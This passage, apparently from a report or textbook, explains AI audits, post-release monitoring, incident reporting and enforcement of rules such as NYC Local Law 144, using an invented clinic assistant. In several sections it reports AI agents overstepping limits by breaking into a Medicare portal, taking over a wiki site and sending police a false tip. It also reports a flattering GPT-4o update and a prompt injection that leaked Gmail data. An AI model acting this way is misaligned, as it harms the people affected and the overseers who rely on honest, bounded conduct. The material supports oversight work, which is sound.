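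Few makers have such plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone (16.7%), and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 among radiology devices cleared in 2025. Those two counts add up to 50, which is more than the 43 reported for all three years. Inconsistent records may partly explain the difference, because the radiology study found that the FDA's database and its device summaries disagreed about nine of 34 devices. The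 study also found that the public summaries didn't specify what decline in performance would lead the maker to retrain the device.

A plan can cover only what the maker foresees. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues consider this a serious limit for innovative AI, whose makers often can't predict its next version (*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, 2026). A company that rents its model also doesn't know what the developer will release next year. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding such plans to EU medical device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea but say it won't help with systems that keep learning in use.

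The clinics can use the FDA's method in their contract. The contract could let the provider adopt a newer version of the same developer's model if the regression test finds no disclosures, the pass rate stays within one point of the audited release, and three days of attacks fail. It would also require the provider to keep the old version ready to restore. Release 4.3 would not meet the first two conditions.

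### The cost of checking and the danger of delay

If the provider releases an update every two weeks and the auditor repeats the 15 days of attacks each time, the testers need 390 working days a year. A yearly audit takes only 15 days of testing but leaves 25 of the 26 releases untested. A certificate's scheduled surveillance audits also miss the releases between them.

The clinics could have the provider run the regression test on every release, pay for three days of attack testing on each new model version, and repeat the full 15 days once a year. With four new model versions a year, that makes 27 days of attack testing. This saves testing time, but three days may be too few, because the testers found the successful attack on release 4.2 only on the sixth day.

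Too much checking can also stop a tool from improving. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers of medical AI to sell a model that stays fixed, even as patients and clinical practice change.

Delay is most dangerous when the update fixes a security fault. If the live assistant discloses patients' data four times a day and a finished fix has to wait four weeks for the auditor, the assistant will make about 112 more disclosures. The contract therefore needs separate rules for emergencies:

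1. Two on-call managers approve the patch by phone, so the provider still meets the audit's criterion on approvals.
2. The patch may only close the fault or switch something off. New features have to wait.
3. Before release, engineers try the original attack again, run about 50 essential cases in English and Spanish, and check that they can undo the patch.
4. The provider tells the clinics and the auditor within a day.
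5. Within five working days, the provider runs the full regression test and the auditor tries to get around the patch.

If the provider misses the last deadline, it should switch off the affected function rather than restore the old version, which would bring back the fault. The auditor should also count emergency updates, since a provider could use them to avoid ordinary checks.

The law allows for quick fixes. According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide lets companies treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack the product or makes known risks worse. In the United States, FDA guidance from 2017 doesn't normally require a new submission for a change that only strengthens a device's cybersecurity.

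## Monitoring the tool after release

Post-deployment monitoring is the planned collection and review of evidence about a tool in real use. Clinics can use it between audits to check whether the last audit's findings still hold. A regression test can stop a bad update before patients see it, but some faults appear only in use, and others arise without an update. For example, if an insurer changes its rules in January, some of the clinic assistant's answers that were correct in December become wrong.

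NIST ran three workshops on the subject in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Drawing on these and on 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, divide monitoring into six categories. Each suggests a question about the clinic assistant:

- **Functionality:** Does it still book the right appointment?
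- **Operation:** Does it answer promptly on a Monday morning, when many patients write at once?
- **Human factors:** Do patients understand its replies?
- **Security:** Is anyone attacking it, and has anyone succeeded?
- **Compliance:** Does the provider still delete conversations after 30 days?
- **Large-scale impacts:** Have patients who dislike writing to a machine stopped making appointments?

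Rao and colleagues collected opinions about monitoring but did not measure how well it works. Participants often reported not knowing what to measure, what level of performance to treat as normal, or how large a change should make them act. Rao and colleagues don't offer answers, so the clinics have to choose their own.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it catches | What it misses |
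| --- | --- | --- |
| **Automatic logs** | Records opened, messages sent, errors and delays, in every conversation | Wrong answers that look normal; events that nobody set the software to record |
| **Random review of conversations** | Faults that patients didn't notice or report | Rare faults |
| **User ratings** | Confusing or irritating replies | Pleasant but wrong answers; the views of people who don't rate |
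| **Complaints** | Harm that matters enough for a patient to write in | Harm that patients don't know about or blame on the clinic |
| **Outside researchers' reports** | Security faults that take skill to find | Parts of the tool that outsiders can't reach |
| **Incident databases** | Faults in similar tools elsewhere | Faults that nobody published; how often any fault occurs |

Logs are the only source that covers every conversation. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to continuously monitor an AI agent's behaviour, decisions and tool use, and to keep comprehensive logs. The clinic assistant's logs are spread across four organisations, and Rao and colleagues say such logs are often difficult to combine. The provider can make this easier by giving each conversation a number that every system records.

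Monitors also have to search the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while gathering files for the outside tester METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone undetected since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as the first four.

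Outside researchers can find faults that don't show up in logs or in what patients report. The security firm Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a user's Gmail account without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware disclosed it, according to *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The clinic assistant also reads text from strangers, so its provider should take reports from outside researchers seriously.

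Outsiders sometimes notice an incident before the company that caused it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and soon learned that its own AI agents were responsible.

Incident databases are useful mainly as a source of ideas about what could go wrong. The number of entries doesn't measure how often a type of tool fails, because each database has its own criteria and depends on what gets reported. The OECD's monitor, which records the Gmail flaw, also has an entry for a four-hour upload failure that caused only inconvenience (OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026)). The AI Incident Database generally lists an incident only if someone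 has already reported it elsewhere, and one participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A clinic manager can still read the new entries every three months and ask whether the same thing could happen with the assistant.

### How long a doubling of failures goes unnoticed

Suppose the assistant books, moves or cancels the wrong appointment in 0.05% of its 40,000 daily conversations. That makes 20 failures a day. If 2% of the affected patients complain, the clinics receive 0.4 complaints a day, or 12 in 30 days.

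Then a change to the records system doubles the failures to 40 a day. The clinics now receive a complaint about every 30 hours instead of every 60, which nobody would notice from one day to the next. They need an alarm that goes off when complaints are too frequent to be bad luck. If complaints arrive independently and average *m* in a given period, the chance of exactly *k* complaints follows the Poisson formula:

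P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

In the table, the alarm is the lowest number of complaints that would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed:

| Days since the doubling | Average if nothing had changed | Average after the doubling | Alarm | Chance that the doubling sets off the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7 complaints | 33% |
| 14 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 11 complaints | 56% |
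| 30 | 12 | 24 | 19 complaints | 87% |

The doubling therefore takes about a month to stand out. By then the assistant has mishandled about 1,200 appointments, 600 of them because of the change. The real delay could be longer, since some patients discover the mistake only when they arrive on the wrong day.

Random review would be even slower at detecting this fault. Staff who read 200 random conversations a day would find one of the original failures every ten days on average, and would have to read 800 a day to find as many as patients report. But random review can find faults that never lead to complaints. If 1% of conversations contained an outdated answer about insurance, staff would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of seeing at least one on the first day. Random review also helps explain a rise in complaints. If complaints double while the share of faulty conversations in the random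 sample stays the same, patients may have found it easier to complain.

To detect rare failures sooner, staff can concentrate on suspicious conversations. Suppose software picks out the 400 conversations a day in which an appointment changed twice within 24 hours, and these include half of the 20 failures. Staff who read 100 of the 400 would find about 2.5 failures a day. In five days they would find about as many as complaints reveal in 30, so they would notice a doubling of the failure rate within a week. This method misses any fault that doesn't involve a second change, so the clinics could split the 200 conversations they review each day evenly between suspicious and random ones.

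### The privacy cost of reading conversations

At 200 a day, staff would read 73,000 conversations a year about people's health and money. If they picked them all at random, a patient who had ten conversations with the assistant in a year would have about a 5% chance that staff read at least one.

Masking names and phone numbers lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of what someone did can identify them even without a name. A receptionist might recognise the only patient who cancelled a hip operation on a particular morning. Summaries of thousands of conversations protect people better, but they lose the detail needed to spot a single mix-up between two patients.

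The clinics can limit the intrusion in several ways:

- Software does every check that doesn't need a reader, such as comparing the patient number on each opened record with that of the logged-in patient.
- Reviewers work at a different clinic from the patient's, see only the part of the conversation they need, and leave a record of each conversation they open.
- They keep the verdict, such as "wrong appointment, release 4.2.1", and not the patient's words.
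- The privacy notice tells patients that staff read a small share of conversations.

A language model could do the first reading instead, but a person would still have to check a sample of its results. If the provider rents that model too, every conversation goes to an outside developer a second time.

The 30-day deletion limit also means that the text of a conversation will be gone if a patient complains about a bill that arrives six weeks later. The clinics would then have only the list of the assistant's actions, if the provider keeps it for more than 30 days. If a complaint arrives within the 30 days, the provider can exempt the conversation from deletion.

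### How user ratings misled OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

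Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old version on measures such as ratings and usage. Those users seemed to like it. The company's tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

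User ratings helped train the model and then helped judge it. A model that learns to please people at the expense of the truth will do well in such a comparison, because people also give pleasing answers higher ratings there.

The account describes OpenAI's early assessment and does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Feedback also helped the company discover its mistake. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, watched usage and user reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the old version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so evidence accumulated far faster than it would at a group of clinics.

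The clinic assistant could go wrong in a similar way. A patient who reads "your insurance covers this" will probably give a thumbs-up, while one who reads "please check with your insurer" may not. In the audit, the assistant answered only 36% of questions about insurance cover correctly. If the provider trained it on these ratings, it could learn to give the reassuring answer more often, and patients would discover any errors when the bill arrived.

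Patients' feedback is still worth collecting if the provider follows some rules:

1. **Check before counting.** Staff compare each complaint with the log before they record a fault. They also check a sample of highly rated answers, because some patients will be pleased with wrong ones.
2. **Record how many people responded.** If thumbs-down ratings rise from 40 to 80 a week, the assistant may have become worse, or the provider may have made the button bigger. One participant in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, leaving only the unhappy ones to answer. The GPT-4o ratings erred in the other direction, so the provider can't correct for the bias by assuming that ratings are always too harsh.
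3. **Ask again later.** A patient can judge an answer about insurance much better after the bill has come.
4. **Judge the model by something it wasn't trained to please.** Billing staff can mark a random sample of answers as right or wrong without seeing the ratings.
5. **Test changes together.** Several improvements that work separately can do harm in combination, as OpenAI found.
6. **Investigate testers' doubts before release.** An experienced tester who dislikes the new version without being able to say why may have noticed something that no test measures. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on such evidence even when the numbers look good.

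If the provider trains on feedback, the result is a new model version that needs the same tests as any other. Training on patients' conversations also requires a legal basis, and a thumbs-up rating does not provide one.

### Two incidents that took months to surface

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In both cases, the company took weeks to discover what its own model had done:

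| | OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Claude Haiku 4.5, police tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Incident** | 19 June | 18 July |
| **Company knew** | By 12 August (54 days later) | 28 September (72 days later) |
| **Company told those affected** | 10 September (29 days later) | 7 October (9 days later) |
| **Total delay** | 83 days | 81 days |

The Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent found a way into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company noticed the incident only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs.

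OpenAI then wrote to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency's staff checked once a day. They saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the message was sent. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation before telling anyone, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

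Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited purchases, logins and anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that they didn't rule out sending forms. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

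Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip to the police, who didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them. The tip had gone to spam, so no investigator had acted on it (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the case among several with "minimal real-world impact". The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

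Both companies had the evidence in their logs on the day of the incident, and the delay was mostly because nobody checked them. The incidents happened during internal testing, where no customer could complain, so they don't show how quickly the companies would find a fault in a product on sale.

Companies' own reports are the most detailed sources on such incidents, but companies choose what to publish. OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki site. Unnamed employees said they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

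### Legal duties and deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a post-market monitoring system. The provider must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, and include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Deployers must also monitor the tool's performance. If they discover a serious incident, they must tell the provider first and then the authorities.

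A serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within a fixed number of days of learning about the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider that needs to release an emergency fix should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version.

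These duties apply to high-risk systems, so they take practical effect on the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

| Law | What has to be reported | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **EU AI Act** | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
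| **Illinois** | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours |
| **New York** | The same | 72 hours |
| **California** | The same | 15 days |
| **EU data protection law** | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, to the regulator |
| **US health privacy law (HIPAA)** | Breaches of unsecured patient records | 60 days at most, to the patients |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Latham & Watkins. California's law is already in force, and those of Illinois and New York take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm's summary of the Illinois Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

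- tampering with or theft of a model's files that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Based on the published facts, neither the Medicare breach nor the false police tip clearly fits this definition, because nobody was hurt. Even a 72-hour deadline might not have shortened the longest part of either delay. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely searches its logs can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

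The data protection deadlines matter most for the clinic assistant because it isn't a high-risk system or a frontier model. If it sent a patient's bill to a stranger in the EU, the clinics would normally have 72 hours after learning of it to tell the regulator. The provider would have to tell the clinics without undue delay, and the contract should set a specific number of hours for this.

### A plan for the clinic assistant

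The clinics and the provider can build their plan in six steps:

1. **Choose the evidence.** They list the harms they fear and name at least one source that would reveal each. A wrong answer about insurance, for example, needs random review, because neither the logs nor the patient will reveal it at the time.
2. **Measure what is normal.** They record each source for two or three months before setting most of the alarms. Leaks of patient data need no such period, because one is too many.
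3. **Set the alarms.** An alarm with a 4% chance of going off by luck each month sounds strict. With ten such alarms, the clinics would still investigate a false one every two or three months, so the first check has to be cheap.
4. **Name the reviewers.** Each source needs a named person and a deputy. The clinics should receive the raw counts, along with the monthly list of changes.
5. **Fix the deadlines.** These start when the evidence arrives, whether or not anyone has read it. Otherwise, a neglected inbox would give the provider more time.
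6. **Decide who has to know.** The auditor needs any finding that casts doubt on one of the audit's five criteria, and the regulator needs what the law requires.

With invented baselines, the result could look like this:

| Evidence | Alarm | Who reviews it | First check | Who else has to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Logs** | One record or message that reaches the wrong patient | Provider's on-call engineer | Within an hour | Clinics and auditor within 24 hours; regulator by the legal deadline |
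| **Complaints** | 19 about wrong appointments in 30 days | Clinics' complaints manager | Within two working days | Provider; auditor if the logs confirm the rise |
| **Suspicious conversations** | 20 wrong appointments in five days | Trained clinic staff | The same day | Provider; auditor if the rise continues |
| **Random review** | 40 faults of any kind in 3,000 conversations, where 30 is normal | Trained clinic staff | Within a week | Provider |
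| **Ratings** | Share of thumbs-down ratings rises by half for a week | Provider's product manager | Within a week | Clinics, in the monthly figures |
| **Outside reports** | One credible report | Provider's security lead | Within two working days | Clinics and auditor within 24 hours of confirmation |
| **Incident databases** | One case that could happen with the assistant | Clinics' risk manager | Every three months | Provider |

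The clinics can switch off a function themselves, but only the issuing body can suspend a certificate, so the provider and that body have to agree beforehand on the grounds for suspension. Reasonable grounds would be a major fault that the provider hasn't fixed within ten working days, a live tool that no longer matches the certificate's scope, missing logs that the provider can't explain, and an incident that the provider hid or reported late.

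A provider that reports a fault on time and fixes it should not have its certificate suspended, even if the fault is serious, such as sending someone's diagnosis to a stranger. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies already have little incentive to report incidents. Suspending a provider's certificate whenever it reports one would also give it a strong reason to stop looking for them.

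The clinics can test the plan with planted problems. Every three months, the auditor has an invented patient complain about a wrong appointment, adds a fake misdirected message to the logs, sends the provider another harmless vulnerability report, and measures how long each takes to reach the right person. The first drill may well go badly, because during the security audit nobody noticed a false statement in the test copy of the help pages for nine days.

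## How audit rules are enforced and why results differ

Two competent auditors could find the same fault in the clinic assistant and report it differently. One might grade the misdirected message as a major nonconformity because it exposes a patient's appointment, while the other might grade it as minor because an attacker first has to get a doctored letter into the system. Shared definitions and test methods would bring their conclusions closer.

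Uneven enforcement is a separate problem from auditors reaching different results. Even if all auditors would reach the same result, an authority may fine one company for skipping an audit and never check another. New York City's law on hiring tools has had both problems.

### What 391 employers published

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. During the law's first year, 155 student investigators searched for the audit summaries and candidate notices of 391 employers. They found 18 summaries (under 5%) and 13 notices.

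These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they don't prove it. An employer with no published audit could be in any of four positions:

- It doesn't use an automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it, for example because managers have the main say.
- It gave up its tool to avoid the law, as some employers did according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.
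- It is breaking the law.

An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published no audit is breaking the rule or isn't covered by it, because employers judge for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. The study calls this "null compliance". Eighteen published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

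The same freedom can also distort the results that employers publish. Nearly all the audits in the study showed impact ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold often used in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer whose tool scored 0.6 could also have stopped using it, or given managers a little more say and declared that the law didn't apply, and the result would never have been published.

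Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten.

Two auditors can also reach different results on the same tool without either making a mistake. The city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers in some circumstances. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women at another. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.75 at the first employer and 0.90 at the second. An auditor who pools the data gets 90 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.83. Applicants to the first employer would then see a result above 0.8, although the ratio there was 0.75.

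### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two about hiring tools in the whole period, the local news site Hoodline (2026) reports. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline directed one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A better hotline would have limited effect,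 because rejected applicants usually can't tell that software ranked them. If the employer also leaves out the notice, they can't tell that it broke the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department's reviewers had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Companies that published audits were probably among the more cooperative employers, and the comparison does not cover those that published none.

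Even a large fine has a low expected cost when enforcement is weak. DLA Piper gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, or about $548,000 for one violation that lasts a year. If an employer thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance of getting caught, the expected cost is about $550, probably less than the price of an audit.

A few months earlier, in June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In reply to the comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had received two complaints in two years and did not check employers that disclosed nothing, so it would have seen no such evidence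 even if non-compliance had been widespread.

The agency accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training, yearly checks that audits are up to date, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found, though it might review some of them. The first two refusals matter most because those measures could have uncovered the employers that publish nothing.

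### What the city has done since

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and put Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, in charge of the department. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) reported that in May the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever. He named more than a dozen companies that the department had pursued or settled with, but none of those cases concerned the hiring-tool law.

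The department can act without complaints. In February it announced compliance warnings to 56,000 employers about the city's law on time off (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Announces Major Expansion of Protected Time Off*, 2026). It could similarly write to large employers to ask whether they use a hiring tool and, if they believe the audit law doesn't cover it, why not.

There are signs that this could happen. In October 2026 Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The law firm WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and says a new research and analytics division will help the department run complex investigations. The firm's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated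 hiring tools now. WilmerHale sells advice on such investigations, so it has some interest in raising concern about them.

The city council has done less. A bill introduced in May would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees and changes nothing for private employers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, describes state bills that would go further by closing the gap for employers who keep a manager in charge. They would also let applicants sue both the employer and the companies that made or sold the tool, and applicants' lawyers could then demand documents that the city never requested.

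### Audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports came out in late 2024. Research on them has found that the audit firms differed in their methods, standards and conclusions.

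Results differ partly because different kinds of firms did the audits. In the first round, Google and Meta hired the accounting firm EY, X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, an AI governance company. Accounting firms follow their profession's general rules for checking a client's claims, while other firms use their own methods. The European Commission's rules for these audits require a "reasonable" level of assurance but give auditors considerable freedom in how they reach it.

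The duties are also open to interpretation. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to minors, and it gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor then decides how large a failure must be to affect the conclusion. If a platform handles 7% of users' complaints too late, an auditor that tolerates 5% would give a negative conclusion, while one that tolerates 10% would give a positive one.

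The differences in method are better evidence of inconsistency than the differences in conclusions. Each platform normally has one auditor a year, so if one firm's conclusions are harsher than another's, the firm may be stricter or its client may have behaved worse. Nobody can tell which until two firms audit the same platform over the same period.

Even when an audit reaches a favorable conclusion, the Commission can investigate the platform itself and disagree. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules. The Commission's power to investigate provides a check on DSA audits that New York's audits long lacked, although it can investigate only a few platforms at a time.

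### How ready the EU is to enforce the AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves most enforcement for high-risk systems to the 27 member states, which need authorities, notified bodies, standards and staff before the rules can work.

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. Those that met it chose different structures. Ireland, for example, spread the work over 15 existing regulators, each with knowledge of its own sector, while Denmark gave the central role to its digital government agency. The Irish approach lets people who understand medicine oversee medical AI, but 15 small teams are more likely than one large team to interpret the same clause differently.

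A country must also assess each organisation that wants to become a notified body. Other member states and the Commission then have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relied on other evidence. The Commission's public NANDO database lists the bodies that have passed and the kinds of product each may assess. Providers should check it before setting a launch date.

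The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work ran late. The quality management standard appeared only in July 2026 and still needs the Commission's formal recognition. The delay matters most for biometric systems. Without recognised standards or the Commission's substitutes, providers of these systems need an assessment from a notified body, and if no such body is available, they cannot lawfully sell them.

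Staff numbers are the hardest to judge. The Commission's AI Office reported more than 125 employees in 2025, but it mainly supervises general-purpose models. The Act requires each national authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and cybersecurity, but does not say how many. Member states must report on these authorities' funding and staff every two years. The first reports were due in August 2025, so the next are due in August 2027, only four months before the rules for most high-risk systems apply.

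The Commission said it postponed those rules mainly because the standards were late and national preparations were slow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could still agree that 16 more months won't help if countries leave the posts unfilled.

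### Measuring whether auditors agree

Suppose two auditors each examine the same 50 tools. Each passes 35 of them (70%):

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Auditor A passes** | 30 | 5 |
| **Auditor A fails** | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 40 tools, or 80%. But two auditors who decided at random would also agree quite often if each passed 70%. Both would pass a tool 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so chance alone gives 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the auditors cover:

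κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These auditors' kappa is about 0.5. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 tools, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.79.

The correction for chance matters most when nearly every tool passes. If each auditor fails two of the 50 tools but they pick different ones, they agree on 46 (92%). The agreement expected by chance is 92.3%, so kappa is slightly below zero. A certification body could truthfully advertise 92% agreement even though its auditors did not agree on a single failure.

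The reviews of 32 companies in New York give a rough real-world example. If the comptroller's 17 potential violations were at 17 different companies and included the one the city had found, the two reviews agreed on 16 of the 32 companies (50%). Chance agreement would be about 47%, which makes kappa about 0.06. The city's verdicts would then have been almost no help in predicting the comptroller's. The assumption of one violation per company may be wrong, since a company can have several.

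Kappa doesn't show which auditor is right. Two auditors as lenient as those in the Gujarat pollution audits could reach a kappa of 1.

It also doesn't show where a disagreement comes from. To find out, a researcher can first give both auditors the same transcripts from the clinic assistant and compare their verdicts, then have each auditor test a fresh copy of the same version. If kappa is 0.9 on the shared transcripts but 0.5 on the separate tests, the auditors judge evidence similarly but gather it differently, and a common test method should help. If kappa is 0.5 on the shared transcripts, they need clearer criteria.

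### Remedies and their drawbacks

**Common test methods** would specify how many conversations an auditor runs, how people mark the replies and whose data counts. They would have removed the difference between 0.75 and 0.83 in the hiring example. However, providers may learn to pass the test. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the method the same but having auditors draw new cases each time, though results would then vary somewhat more.

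The regulator can catch auditors who follow a common method carelessly by re-auditing a shared sample of each firm's finished work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. It can also send every firm the same test tool with a known fault, such as a message function that accepts any recipient, and count how many firms find it. Unlike kappa, the second method shows which firms are right. Both methods need expert staff. A department that says it isn't an expert in AI would have to pay a second audit firm that doesn't depend on the same clients.

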